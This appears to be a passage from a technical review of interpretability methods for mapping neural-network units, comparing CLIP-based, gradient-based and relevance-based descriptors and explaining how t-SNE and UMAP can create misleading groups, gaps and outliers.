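DORA and NeuroCartography both rely on the responses of the network under study to decide which units are alike. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, leave this decision to a second model. They take about 30 images that excite a unit most and crop each one to the part that contributed to the response. They then pass the crops through a model such as CLIP, which turns each crop into a list of numbers. The unit's descriptor is the average of these lists:

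descriptor of unit k = (1/30) × Σ CLIP(crop)

The distance between two descriptors is based on their cosine, and UMAP is used to draw the map. In the map of the layer before the output of a ResNet50 network, units related to animals were on the left and units related to transport were in the middle. More than a hundred units were related to dogs.

CLIP handles text as well as pictures, so users can search the layer by typing a word. A search for "watermark" found units that respond to text laid over an image, so no one had to look for outliers first. Searches for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford found no matching units.

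SemanticLens can also put units from separately trained networks on one map, which isn't normally possible using their weights. Dreyer and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet50 this way. The less thoroughly trained one used a single mop-like unit to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while the other had a unit specifically for the dog.

CLIP's lists for pictures and its lists for text occupy separate regions of the same space. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which also uses CLIP to interpret other vision models, corrects for this by subtracting the average from each kind of list. The gap doesn't separate units from one another on a SemanticLens map, because all their descriptors come from pictures. But words plotted as extra points would probably clump together, away from the units they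 describe. Dreyer and colleagues instead colour the units by their similarity to a word.

### When the second model has its own idea of similarity

In SemanticLens, the network under study selects the images and influences how they are cropped, but only the second model, CLIP, determines which units are close. If CLIP gives two kinds of picture similar embeddings, the units that detect them will be neighbours, even if the network depends on telling them apart. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a zebra's stripes and those of a striped boarfish. The patterns are similar in meaning, but a network that has to distinguish the animals may use their detectors for opposite purposes. Conversely, two units that do much the same job in the network can be far apart if their top images show subjects to which CLIP gives dissimilar embeddings.

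Dreyer and colleagues compared SemanticLens with the judgement of more than 200 people and reported correlations above 0.74. For similarity between units, the agreement depended on which model supplied the descriptors, and newer versions of CLIP generally did better. So units in the same layer can have different neighbours depending on which model supplies the descriptors. A map that agrees with people may also misrepresent the network, which may group images in ways that neither people nor CLIP would choose.

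A semantic map can miss units that carry information about a concept, as an experiment with skin images shows. Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions, using a version of CLIP trained on images of skin. They found units that responded to rulers, plasters and reddish skin, none of which should affect the diagnosis, and removed 40 of the layer's 512 units. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly. But when the researchers added a red tint to the images, accuracy on the non-melanoma cases still fell by more than 20%. The remaining units evidently still carried information about redness, although the search hadn't identified them as redness detectors. Only retraining the network on altered images made it much less sensitive.

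*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) more directly compares different definitions of similarity, though for neurons in the visual system of monkeys. The study took the 15 images that excited each neuron most and described them in six ways, including the activity they evoked across the neural population, the output of a vision model called DINOv3, and the output of a language model given captions of the images. Each description produced a separate table of similarities between neurons. To keep the comparison fair, the study used seven of each neuron's images to group the neurons and the other eight to compare the tables.

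The tables agreed only partly. The vision model's similarities were closest to those from neural activity, and the language model's were consistently further away. If artificial networks behave the same way, a map built from captions will be easier to label than one built from the images, but it will represent the units' responses less accurately.

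## What do maps built from gradients show?

A map built from gradients places filters close together when they have similar effects on the network's output. A gradient describes how a filter's response affects later layers, whereas weights, activations and strongest inputs describe what makes the filter respond. Two filters that detect the same thing can therefore be far apart on the map if one counts as evidence for a class and the other as evidence against it.

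Maps built from gradients are rare. ReVACNN provided them for very small layers, but later studies that compare units by their gradients mostly group the units instead of mapping them.

### Three descriptors that use gradients

Let a be a unit's activation and y an output of the network, such as its score for "cat" before it converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient ∂y/∂a is the rate at which y changes as a increases. If it is 2, raising a by 0.1 raises y by about 0.2. Calculating the gradient for every image in a dataset gives a list of numbers for each unit. If y is the training loss instead, a positive gradient means that a stronger activation would increase the network's error.

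Two other descriptors are easy to confuse with this one:

| Descriptor | Question it answers | How to combine positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to the activation | How would the output change if the filter responded slightly more? | Add the gradients |
| Activation × gradient | Roughly how much does the output owe to the filter's present response? | Multiply at each position, then add |
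| Gradient with respect to the weights | How would training adjust this filter? | Multiply each input patch by its gradient, then add |

How positions are combined can change the result. Suppose a filter has activations of 4 and 1 at two positions, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5. The gradients add up to 0, so raising both activations equally would leave y unchanged. Multiplying each activation by its gradient before adding gives 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, which estimates how much y would fall without the filter. Keeping the positions separate avoids this cancellation, but then the same effect at two different positions counts as a difference.

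The gradient with respect to a filter's weights depends on both the filter's input and how its output affects the loss. Filters with similar gradients are about to change in similar ways. Once training has settled, the average gradient over the training set is close to zero for every filter, so a map of the averages would mostly show noise. The gradient is therefore more useful as a descriptor during training.

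### Two units with the same activations and opposite effects

Suppose units 1 and 2 always have the same activation, and the output is y = a₁ − a₂. Their descriptors for three images might be:

| Descriptor | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 5, 1) | Correlation 1 |
| Gradient | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, −1) | Cosine −1 |
| Activation × gradient | (2, 5, 1) | (−2, −5, −1) | Cosine −1 |

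An activation map puts the two units at the same point, and a gradient map based on cosine distance puts them far apart. Both maps are correct because the units detect the same thing but aren't interchangeable. Removing only unit 2 as a duplicate would change y from 0 on all three images to 2, 5 and 1, although removing both units would leave it at 0.

The choice of distance matters here too. The gradients don't vary between images, so their correlation is undefined and only the cosine works. Absolute cosine distance would put the units back at the same point.

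The opposite case is just as common. If an ear detector and a whisker detector both raise the score for "cat" with a weight of 1, their gradients are identical even if they never respond to the same photograph. Neighbours on a gradient map may so detect different things. In the last hidden layer, the gradient of a class score is the unit's outgoing weight, whatever the image. A map based on one class score would then have only one distinct number per unit, enough to arrange the units along a line but not on a plane.

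### Do units with similar inputs have similar effects?

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two kinds of similarity directly. They call a measure "upstream" if it describes what drives two units and "downstream" if it describes what the units do to the output. They used two of each:

- Covariance (upstream) measures whether the units' activations rise and fall together across images.
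- Input sensitivity (upstream) compares the units' gradients with respect to the pixels. It is high if the same small changes to an image would affect both units.
- Output sensitivity (downstream) compares the gradients of the ten class scores with respect to each unit.
- The loss Hessian (downstream) is the second derivative ∂²L/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ. It measures how a change in one unit alters the other's effect on the loss L.

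They averaged each measure over test images and took the absolute value. They also tried a normalised version of each, dividing the similarity of units i and j by √(Sᵢᵢ Sⱼⱼ), for eight measures in all. Normalised covariance is |r|, the similarity used in Rauber and colleagues' maps. Normalised output sensitivity is the absolute cosine between two gradient descriptors that cover every class score on every image. The researchers therefore compared the distances that an activation map and a gradient map would use, although they drew neither map.

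Both of these measures use absolute values, so units 1 and 2 in the example above would count as perfectly similar. Any disagreement in the results must come from something other than a reversal of sign.

The networks were fully connected and classified MNIST digits. In the first version of the paper, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, using 30 settings for three common ways of preventing overfitting. They kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. The published version adds wider and deeper networks, bringing the total to over 300.

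To sort each layer into groups, they maximised a score called modularity:

Q = share of all similarity that falls within groups − share expected by chance

Suppose a layer has four units that form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 otherwise. If each pair is a group, all the similarity falls within groups, compared with half by chance, so Q is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If all four units are in one group, Q is 1 − 1 = 0. The program starts with a quick approximate split and then tries moving one unit at a time. It also sets the number of groups, which was rarely more than six for 64 units.

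Lange and colleagues expected all eight measures to give similar groups. The upstream measures mostly agreed, and so did the downstream ones, but the two families showed little agreement with each other. The split persisted in the wider and deeper networks. A layer can have several almost equally good groupings, so different groups don't prove that the similarities differ. The researchers therefore also scored the groups from each measure using the similarities from the others, and this broadly confirmed the split.

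The upstream measures agreed with each other only after training, but the downstream measures already agreed in untrained networks. The downstream agreement is probably partly mathematical, because in a ReLU network the loss Hessian is built from the same gradients as output sensitivity. The two downstream measures therefore aren't independent checks on each other.

The study is good evidence that an activation map can't replace a gradient map in small networks. But the groups are broad, so the closest pairs of units might still be close by both measures. Lange and colleagues also think the two families may agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks.

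They also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, greatly increased modularity in the original networks without adding many groups. Units within each group had become near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could substitute for another. A clump of similar units on any filter map may therefore result from the training method rather than an oversized layer.

### How Concept Relevance Propagation groups filters

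Relevance is a close relative of activation × gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score for one class and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs:

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zᵢⱼ is the activation of input i times its weight, and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 4 and −1. They add up to 3, so the inputs get relevances of 8 and −2, which still add up to 6. The negative value means the second input counted against the class. In a ReLU network without biases, this basic rule gives exactly activation × gradient, but practical versions use modified rules for some layers.

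*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) extended the method so that relevance can pass through only chosen filters. This shows which parts of an image matter to a class through a particular filter. Adding up the relevance across the filter's activation map gives the filter's total relevance for that image.

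These totals could serve as a descriptor, but Achtibat and colleagues don't use them to position the filters. They do use t-SNE, with a distance based on activations:

1. For each filter, they select reference images in which the filter is most relevant. They used 40 per filter.
2. They run filter A's images through the network and calculate the cosine between the activation maps of A and B for each image, then average the results.
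3. They do the same with filter B's images and average the two figures to get a similarity ρ.
4. They give t-SNE the distance 1 − ρ.

Relevance affects the map only through the choice of images. Two filters are neighbours if they respond at the same positions in those images, whatever their effect on the output.

On the map of a late layer in a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, one cluster contained filters for buttons, keys and roofing shingles. Achtibat and colleagues then calculated the relevance of four of these filters for two classes:

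| Filter | What its reference images show | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard keys | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | Little or none | Little or none |

All four filters responded to the buttons in the photographs. Filters 7 and 357 resemble units 1 and 2 in the example above, with similar activations and opposite effects. Filter 446 mattered most for a third class, "typewriter keyboard". Merging the cluster into a single "button" filter would lose a distinction that helps separate the classes. However, the evidence consists of example photographs, and Achtibat and colleagues don't report how often neighbours on the map have opposite relevance.

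They also tested relevance by switching off filters in another VGG-16 layer, which has 512 filters. On average over 250 images, removing the 14 most relevant reduced the network's confidence in its prediction by 85%. About 300 filters played no part in a typical prediction. A descriptor made of relevance totals would therefore contain many values near zero, and a map based on it would need images from many classes to give most filters a meaningful position.

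### Recent work on grouping units by attribution

The closest recent work to a gradient map is on language models. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group units in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using two lists for each prompt. The first shows how much each input token (a word or part of a word) contributes to the unit's activation. The second shows the unit's activation × gradient for each of the most likely next tokens. They often found units with similar input lists but opposing effects on the output, so the pattern in the two-unit example also occurs in language models.

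To keep such units apart, Arora and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity for each list, replace negative values with zero, and combine the two results, u and v, as 2uv/(u + v). A pair of units with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Units 1 and 2 would score 0. They then average the scores over prompts and apply spectral clustering, which finds groups in a table of similarities.

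They tested this on questions about state capitals. When they joined the two lists and ran k-means with 16 groups, 14.4% of the pairs within groups had opposite effects on every output considered. With their own method, which was designed to avoid such pairs, it was 0.1%. The groups were not well separated. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean clearer groups, they scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. A t-SNE map of the same similarities might show no obvious gaps.

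Other recent studies are further from a gradient-based filter map. *NEAT* (2025) groups language-model neurons by a single score each, so a two-dimensional layout would show little. *DUNE* (2026) clusters the occasions on which one unit responds by which earlier units contributed, so a map of its data would have a point for each occasion instead of each unit. The UMAP maps by Dreyer and colleagues don't use gradients to position the units. There is therefore little evidence about what a gradient map of a large convolutional layer looks like.

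### When gradients are misleading

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a filter's activation, but removing the filter is usually a large change. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(a − 5), where a is the filter's activation. At a = 8 the unit's output is 3 and the gradient is 1, so activation × gradient is 8, but switching off the filter would reduce the output by only 3. At a = 4 the gradient is 0, although an activation above 5 would affect the output.

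Saturation can hide important filters. If y can't exceed 1 and two filters each contribute 1, the gradient is zero for both. Removing either one leaves y at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. The usual classification loss has a similar problem. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is −0.01 when the network gives that class a probability of 99%, and −0.9 when the probability is 10%. A map based on the loss therefore depends mainly on images that the network finds difficult, which is a reason to use class scores instead.

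When a filter is inactive, its activation × gradient is zero, and the ReLU makes the gradient with respect to its weights zero too. But the gradient with respect to the activation after the ReLU may not be zero, because a change in that activation would still affect later layers. A map built from this last gradient can therefore place a dead filter among live ones.

A filter's neighbours also depend on the chosen output. Achtibat and colleagues found a VGG-16 filter, number 361, that helped the network recognise "safe" and "whistle" through watermarks on the photographs. For "puma" it picked up whiskers, and for "spider web" the web itself. A map based only on the score for "safe" would place this filter without regard to its effect on the other three classes.

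How closely gradients match real effects varies between networks. Researchers can check by activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates the same change from a gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the formula as

estimated effect = (a(x) − a(x′)) × ∂L/∂a, with the gradient taken at x′

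where x′ is the present input, x is the input that supplies the replacement, and L is the quantity being measured. If the replacement is zero, the estimate is activation × gradient with the sign reversed.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the estimates with real replacements in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089, and not statistically significant, in π0.5. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists several known causes of error, including effects that cancel out and a bias from softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions. *RelP* (2025) tries to improve the estimates by replacing ordinary gradients with rules from relevance propagation, and Arora and colleagues use this version. These results come from models designed differently from the convolutional networks in most filter maps, but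 the large difference between GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 is a good reason to check some filters by ablation before relying on a gradient map.

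## Which patterns on the map come from the algorithm?

t-SNE can draw clear groups where the original distances contain none, and it can give a loose family of filters the same width on the map as a set of near-copies. These effects arise in the layout step, so they can appear whether the descriptors are weights, activations, strongest inputs or gradients. Most of them follow from the formulas, which helps in deciding how much a visible pattern is worth as evidence.

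### Groups in random data

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on 500 random points from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. The cloud has no groups, but at a perplexity of 2 the map showed distinct clumps. At a perplexity of 30 the points were almost evenly spaced, which is a fair picture of the cloud because its points are all similar distances apart.

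The clumps come from small chance differences in distance. Two points in this cloud are typically 14 apart, give or take 1, so no point has an especially close neighbour. But a perplexity of 2 makes the program narrow each bell curve until about two neighbours have most of the probability. Those neighbours attract the point strongly, while dozens of others only slightly further away barely attract it.

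This is awkward for filter maps, because people often look for very small families. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, argue that perplexity should roughly match the size of the groups one expects to find. For a family of three near-copies, that means a perplexity of about 3, a setting at which random data also forms clumps. If a small clump appears only at such a low setting, the map can't show whether it is a real family or chance. A group that persists at several settings is more convincing. Very high settings can merge real groups. In another example by Wattenberg and colleagues, this happened to two clusters at a perplexity of 100, which was more than the number of points.

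### Close pairs

Two filters that lie side by side on the map are usually among each other's nearest neighbours by the original distance. They aren't necessarily similar, because t-SNE finds neighbours even for a filter that has little in common with any other.

The map also has to leave out many close pairs. A point on a plane can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others, but in a space with many dimensions, one filter can be the nearest neighbour of every other filter in the layer. Most of those pairs can't be nearest neighbours on the map.

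Such a filter can also hide real groups. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated. When they added a single point at the average position of all the others, the two groups disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, almost every point is closer to the average than to the other members of its own cluster, so the new point took much of the probability that had linked members of the same cluster. A single such point affected UMAP less, although adding several could change the shape of its clusters a lot.

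A dead filter could have the same effect. Suppose the user scales the descriptors to length 1 to compare filters by cosine, but leaves the dead filter's descriptor as zeros. The squared distance from the dead filter to any other filter is then 1, while two unrelated live filters have a squared distance of 2. In a layer with one dead filter and 63 unrelated live ones, t-SNE would assign the dead filter about 60% of each live filter's probability at a perplexity of 10, and about a third at a perplexity of 30. Two live filters are closer to each other than to the dead one only if their cosine similarity is above 0.5, so it is best to remove dead filters before making this kind of map.

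### The size of groups and the gaps between them

The width of a group on the map is almost no evidence of how alike its members are. Wattenberg and colleagues made two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size. This happens because t-SNE sets a separate bandwidth for each point. If the filters in one family are ten times closer together than those in another, their bandwidths are also about ten times smaller, so the ratio of distance to bandwidth stays about the same, and so do the probabilities.

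So a tight clump is weaker evidence of redundancy than people usually assume. Its filters may be near-copies, or they may just be more similar to each other than to the rest of the layer. One remedy is to colour each point by the distance to its nearest neighbour in the original space. Another is to use a variant designed to keep density visible. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) mention two, den-SNE and densMAP, in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*.

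Gaps are hard to interpret for a different reason. With a bandwidth of 1, the bell curve's height is about 0.00000002 at a distance of 6, and at a distance of 30 it has 195 zeros after the decimal point. Both heights are practically zero, so a group 6 away and a group 30 away have almost the same effect on the cost function. The width of the gap on the map then depends mainly on how the groups repel each other.

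Perplexity can affect how well the gaps between clusters on the map reflect their real distances. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities the clusters looked equally far apart, but at 50 the gaps reflected the real arrangement well, presumably because each point's neighbourhood now reached into other clusters. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing well. Distances between clusters may therefore be easier to show for a small layer than for a large dataset, but the layer's families of filters will probably differ in size, and the same perplexity has to be used for all of them.

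In *Exploring Neural Network Hidden Layer Activity Using Vector Fields*, Cantareira, Etemad and Paulovich (2020) compared maps of images from different stages of training. They rejected a version of t-SNE designed for such sequences because the distances between groups on its maps are unreliable and change with the perplexity. They instead used a method based on UMAP, which they called a reasonable compromise.

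### Position and the starting layout

Left, right, top and bottom have no meaning on a t-SNE map. The function t-SNE minimizes depends only on the distances between points, so rotating or mirroring the map doesn't change its value.

Which groups end up next to each other also depends on where the points started, so it is a less reliable sign of similarity than it seems. Two filters with probability p attract each other with a force of 4pm/(1 + m²), where m is their distance on the map. The force is 2p at a distance of 1 but only about 0.4p at 10. If related filters start on opposite sides of the map with other groups between them, their attraction may be too weak to bring them together.

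t-SNE can tangle even very simple data. Linderman and Steinerberger (*Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, 2017) ran a standard t-SNE program with its default settings on points along a straight line. From a random start, the line became tangled during early exaggeration, and the rest of the run didn't untangle it.

In 2021, Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman argued that the starting layout is critical for preserving the overall structure of the data in both t-SNE and UMAP. Jeon and colleagues, summarising this work, say that a map's faithfulness depends heavily on the starting layout and that PCA is the recommended choice. When a filter map starts from PCA, much of its large-scale arrangement probably comes from PCA. That makes the arrangement more meaningful, but it can only be as good as a flat projection of the layer.

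A PCA start also makes repeated runs less informative, because maps that begin from the same layout will agree closely whether or not the pattern is real. Testing whether a gap or an arrangement is stable requires different starts, such as the PCA positions with random shifts added.

### Isolated points

A lone filter at the edge of the map may be unusual, but t-SNE is poor at showing how unusual it is. Bergam and colleagues measured how isolated a point is by dividing the width of the empty strip between it and the other points by the diameter of the rest of the data (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They proved that on a finished t-SNE map this ratio can't exceed about 3.3 plus an amount that shrinks as the number of points grows. In practice, the ratio was rarely above 0.2, even when the point was much more isolated in the original data.

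The averaging step in t-SNE ensures that every filter is attracted to other filters, so an outlier can move outwards on the map only until this attraction balances the repulsion.

In a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent records with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones separate. In another test, Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 outliers to a set of 2,225 news articles, and the map still showed the articles' clusters as clearly as before. Outliers can therefore be common in the data without changing the map much.

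Jeon and colleagues nevertheless list finding outliers among the tasks that suit t-SNE, based on earlier user studies and other tests. Their definition of the task includes deciding whether a point belongs to a cluster, and t-SNE may be adequate for that. The proof and the fraud example are more relevant to finding the strangest filters in a layer, and both are reasons to work from the original distances, as Bykov and colleagues did in DORA.

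### How t-SNE can cut a circle of edge filters

Suppose a layer has 36 edge filters with orientations 10 degrees apart, all the way round. Each is a mixture of the earlier filters V and H, scaled to length 1. Each filter is 0.17 from its two neighbours and 2 from the one opposite. The filters are evenly spaced on a circle, with no boundary between vertical and horizontal ones. The circle lies in a plane, so PCA would draw it exactly.

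At a perplexity of 5, a filter's probabilities are as follows:

| Difference in orientation | Probability of each of the two filters |
|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 31% |
| 20 degrees | 14% |
| 30 degrees | 4% |
| 40 degrees or more | Under 1% |

Nearly all the attraction is between filters at most 30 degrees apart. If the filters start at random positions, pieces of the circle can contract in the wrong places, with other filters between them. Two ends that should join then have only six pairs of filters with much attraction between them: one 10 degrees apart, two 20 degrees apart and three 30 degrees apart. This attraction weakens as the ends move apart, while the filters in between repel both ends. The map can then show an open arc or several separate pieces.

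Suppose the circle breaks into four pieces on the map. The two filters on either side of a gap are still 0.17 apart in the layer, just like every other pair of neighbours. One piece may contain mostly vertical edges and another mostly horizontal edges, which makes them easy to label. But the labels aren't evidence that the groups are real, because breaking the circle anywhere else would have produced groups that were just as easy to label.

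Wattenberg and colleagues saw this kind of break with points on a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions. In five runs at a perplexity of 2, t-SNE drew a circle twice and broke the loop in the other three, differently each time. Five runs at a perplexity of 50 gave the same picture apart from rotation and mirroring. If a gap in a ring of filters moves from run to run, t-SNE almost certainly created it.

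A real layer is unlikely to cover all orientations evenly, and t-SNE can exaggerate the uneven parts. Suppose two neighbouring filters are missing from the circle, which leaves a gap of 30 degrees. At a perplexity of 5, t-SNE assigns only about 17% of the probability for a filter at the edge of the gap to filters on the far side, compared with 50% if none were missing, because it adjusts the bandwidth to suit the closer neighbours. A break in the map at this point would reflect a real shortage of filters at two orientations, but the filters on either side would still belong to one continuous family.

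t-SNE can also draw rings and curves that aren't in the data. When Wattenberg and colleagues placed a compact group inside another group 50 times as spread out, the outer one became a ring at a perplexity of 50. Two parallel lines of points bowed outwards, because t-SNE expands the denser middle of each line. Stopping a run too early can squeeze a cluster into a line or even a point.

A method that works in the original space is safer for finding loops. In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) point out that t-SNE and UMAP don't necessarily show loops and branches, so they use Mapper instead. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson used the same method to find circles of edge filters. When Rathore and colleagues applied Mapper to a noisy circle of points, its clusters joined into a closed loop. Mapper has its own settings, but it can't break a loop merely because the points started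 in the wrong places on a plane.

### When t-SNE provably separates real clusters

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE finds clusters under certain conditions. The theorem by Linderman and Steinerberger concerns early exaggeration, when the program multiplies the original probabilities by a factor α. It requires three things:

- Any two members of a cluster of size s have a probability pᵢⱼ of at least 1/(10ns), where n is the number of points.
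- α times the step size h, times a point's total probability with the rest of its cluster, is between 0.01 and 0.9.
- All the points start within 0.01 of the centre in each direction.

The points of each cluster then contract quickly into a small ball, which is smaller if t-SNE assigns little probability to pairs that link them to points in other clusters. The theorem doesn't guarantee that two clusters contract to different places, but Linderman and Steinerberger consider it extremely unlikely that they would end up in the same place after a random start.

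Arora, Hu and Kothari proved that the clusters also stay apart, under stricter conditions. Each cluster must have a value b such that no two members have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and each member has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b. The squared distance between points in different clusters must be at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b values. With suitable settings, t-SNE then has at least a 99% probability of placing the members of every cluster at most half as far from each other as from any point outside it.

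Neither proof covers a typical layer with the usual settings, an α of 12 and an h of 200. The figures below are for 256 filters in k = 2 clear groups, taking each filter's total probability with its own group to be about 1/256:

| Theorem | Requirement | Layer of 256 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Linderman and Steinerberger | α × h × the filter's probability with its own group is at most 0.9 | About 9.4 |
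| Arora, Hu and Kothari | k is far below n^(1/5) | n^(1/5) is about 3 |
| Arora, Hu and Kothari | α is far above k²√n log n and far below n | α would have to be above 355 and below 256 |

Linderman and Steinerberger describe the standard settings as suitable for up to roughly 20,000 points, but by this arithmetic those settings exceed their upper limit for layers with fewer than about 2,700 filters. Reducing h to about 19 fixes this. That corresponds to a learning rate of about 5 in scikit-learn, whose gradient includes a factor of 4 that their formula leaves out. No setting can satisfy the last row of the table for a layer of this size. With two groups, no value of α meets both limits until the layer has about 700 filters.

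The theorem also doesn't cover layers with near-duplicate filters, which people hope to find on a filter map. If two filters in a family have a squared distance of 0.01 and the typical value b is 1, γ must be at least 99. In a layer of 256 filters, filters in different families would then need a squared distance of at least 550 for the theorem to apply.

t-SNE often separates clusters even when these conditions aren't met and no theorem applies, but not always. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yang, Chen and Corander, who found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE didn't show even after reasonable tuning.

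Linderman and Steinerberger also found that, with suitable settings, early exaggeration behaves much like spectral clustering, the method that ADAG uses to group units. They warn that agreement between the two methods may therefore be weak confirmation. This applies when someone colours a t-SNE map by spectral clusters and finds that the colours match the groups.

### The same map from strong and weak clusters

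These theorems assume that the data has real clusters and show that groups then appear on the map, so they don't establish that groups on the map imply clear clusters in the data. Bergam and colleagues proved that you can't tell from a map how strong the clusters are.

Their proof relies on a simple property of t-SNE. Adding the same number to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged, because it multiplies every term in the formula for p(j|i), above and below the line, by the same factor. Take filter A from the earlier example, with B, C and D at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and add 100 to each:

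| Neighbour of A | Distance before | Distance after | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 10.05 | 0.81 |
| C | 2 | 10.20 | 0.18 |
| D | 3 | 10.44 | 0.01 |

D was three times as far away as B and is now only 4% further away, but t-SNE treats the two cases identically.

Bergam and colleagues measured the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, this is the average distance to the nearest other cluster minus the average distance within the point's own cluster, divided by the larger of the two averages. If the averages are 3 and 1, the score is 0.67. Adding 100 to all the squared distances lowers it to 0.04 but leaves the map the same. Any dataset with clusters has a counterpart whose score is arbitrarily close to zero, and t-SNE has the same possible final maps for both at every perplexity. The theorem applies whenever there are two or more clusters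 with at least two members each, so it covers a layer of any size.

The equality is no longer exact if PCA reduces the descriptors first, but datasets with very different scores still gave similar maps in the group's experiments. UMAP's clusters also looked much the same for a real dataset and its weakly clustered counterpart, though the clusters' positions changed.

A layer could easily resemble the weakly clustered case. Suppose filters in the same family share part of their descriptor, but each also has a large component of its own, unrelated to the others and with a squared length of 50. Unrelated components are nearly at right angles in a long descriptor, so they add about 100 to the squared distance between any two filters. If these components are noise, leaving them out of the map is useful because it reveals the families, as Bergam and colleagues also acknowledge. But if they describe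 what each filter does in the network, the map hides most of the difference between members of the same family.

The order of the distances doesn't change, so the map can still correctly show which filters are nearest to each other. A tight group can be evidence that its filters are closer to each other than to the rest, but not that they are much closer.

The map can also be very unstable when all the distances are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at equal distances and changed the distances by at most 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different maps. For a given number of points, every final map that t-SNE can produce can come from distances this close to equal. They chose the changes deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often such differences arise by accident. But the distances between ordinary filters in a deep layer can also be nearly equal, so a weight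 map of such a layer could depend on very small differences.

### Can people recognise a poorly trained layer?

People often take well-separated groups on a map as a sign that a network has learned well. Draganov and Dohn list 45 papers that use t-SNE or UMAP to look at what a network has learned. They informally tested whether people could spot a less accurate network from its map. They trained an image network, VGG11, on MNIST with a low learning rate and mapped the output of its last convolutional layer at four stages of training. The network was 72% accurate at one stage and more than 90% accurate at the other three. They showed colleagues the t-SNE and UMAP maps and asked which stage was the least accurate, and about half answered correctly.

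Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so the maps may have helped a little. Draganov and Dohn don't report how many people took part, and they used only one network and one easy dataset. Their result is a reason to distrust judgements of quality based on how tidy a map looks, but it isn't direct evidence about filter maps, because their points were images. Tidiness could be a better or worse guide to quality in filter maps. It could be worse because a layer can have specialised groups of units and still contribute little to accuracy.

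### The case for using t-SNE anyway

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual analytics papers and interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods and eight who study them. They judge t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances or densities, or for deciding how well separated labelled classes are. This last limitation matters for filter maps coloured by class, such as those by Rauber and colleagues, because readers may take cleaner patches of colour as evidence of better separation.

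The reviewers attribute misuse mainly to limited knowledge of the methods. In 44% of the papers, the researchers did not explain why they chose their method, and several interviewees regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". Published warnings had done little to change this.

t-SNE finds groups that simpler methods miss, which is the best argument for using it. Arora, Hu and Kothari mapped ten overlapping clusters whose centres were only half a cluster radius apart. t-SNE separated the clusters, while PCA and a random projection merged them into a uniform mass. Jeon and colleagues cite a user study by Xia and colleagues in which t-SNE and UMAP were the most effective methods for identifying clusters.

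For exploration, a method that sometimes shows false groups may be preferable to one that misses real ones, as long as someone checks the groups against the original distances. A layer of 256 filters has only 32,640 pairs, and a computer can calculate all their distances in well under a second. The objections to t-SNE are much stronger when the map itself is the evidence, as when a paper shows a picture with clear groups and gives no distances.

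## How can a map be checked against the original distances?

Anyone with the table of original distances can check a filter map by comparing each filter's nearest neighbours in the table with its nearest neighbours on the map. For a layer of 64 filters this takes seconds. A good match shows that the map is consistent with the chosen distance, but not that the distance was a sensible choice or that neighbouring filters do the same job in the network.

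### A procedure for 64 filters

This procedure leaves the choice of a picture until late, which makes it harder to pick the one with the nicest groups.

1. Set aside any dead filters. Calculate the distance between every pair of the others and save the table, with a note of the layer, the images, the descriptor and the distance.
2. Sort each row of the table, so that every filter has a list of the other 63 from nearest to furthest.
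3. Run t-SNE from the table at perplexities of 5, 10 and 15, with 20 different starting layouts for each. Save all 60 maps and their final costs.
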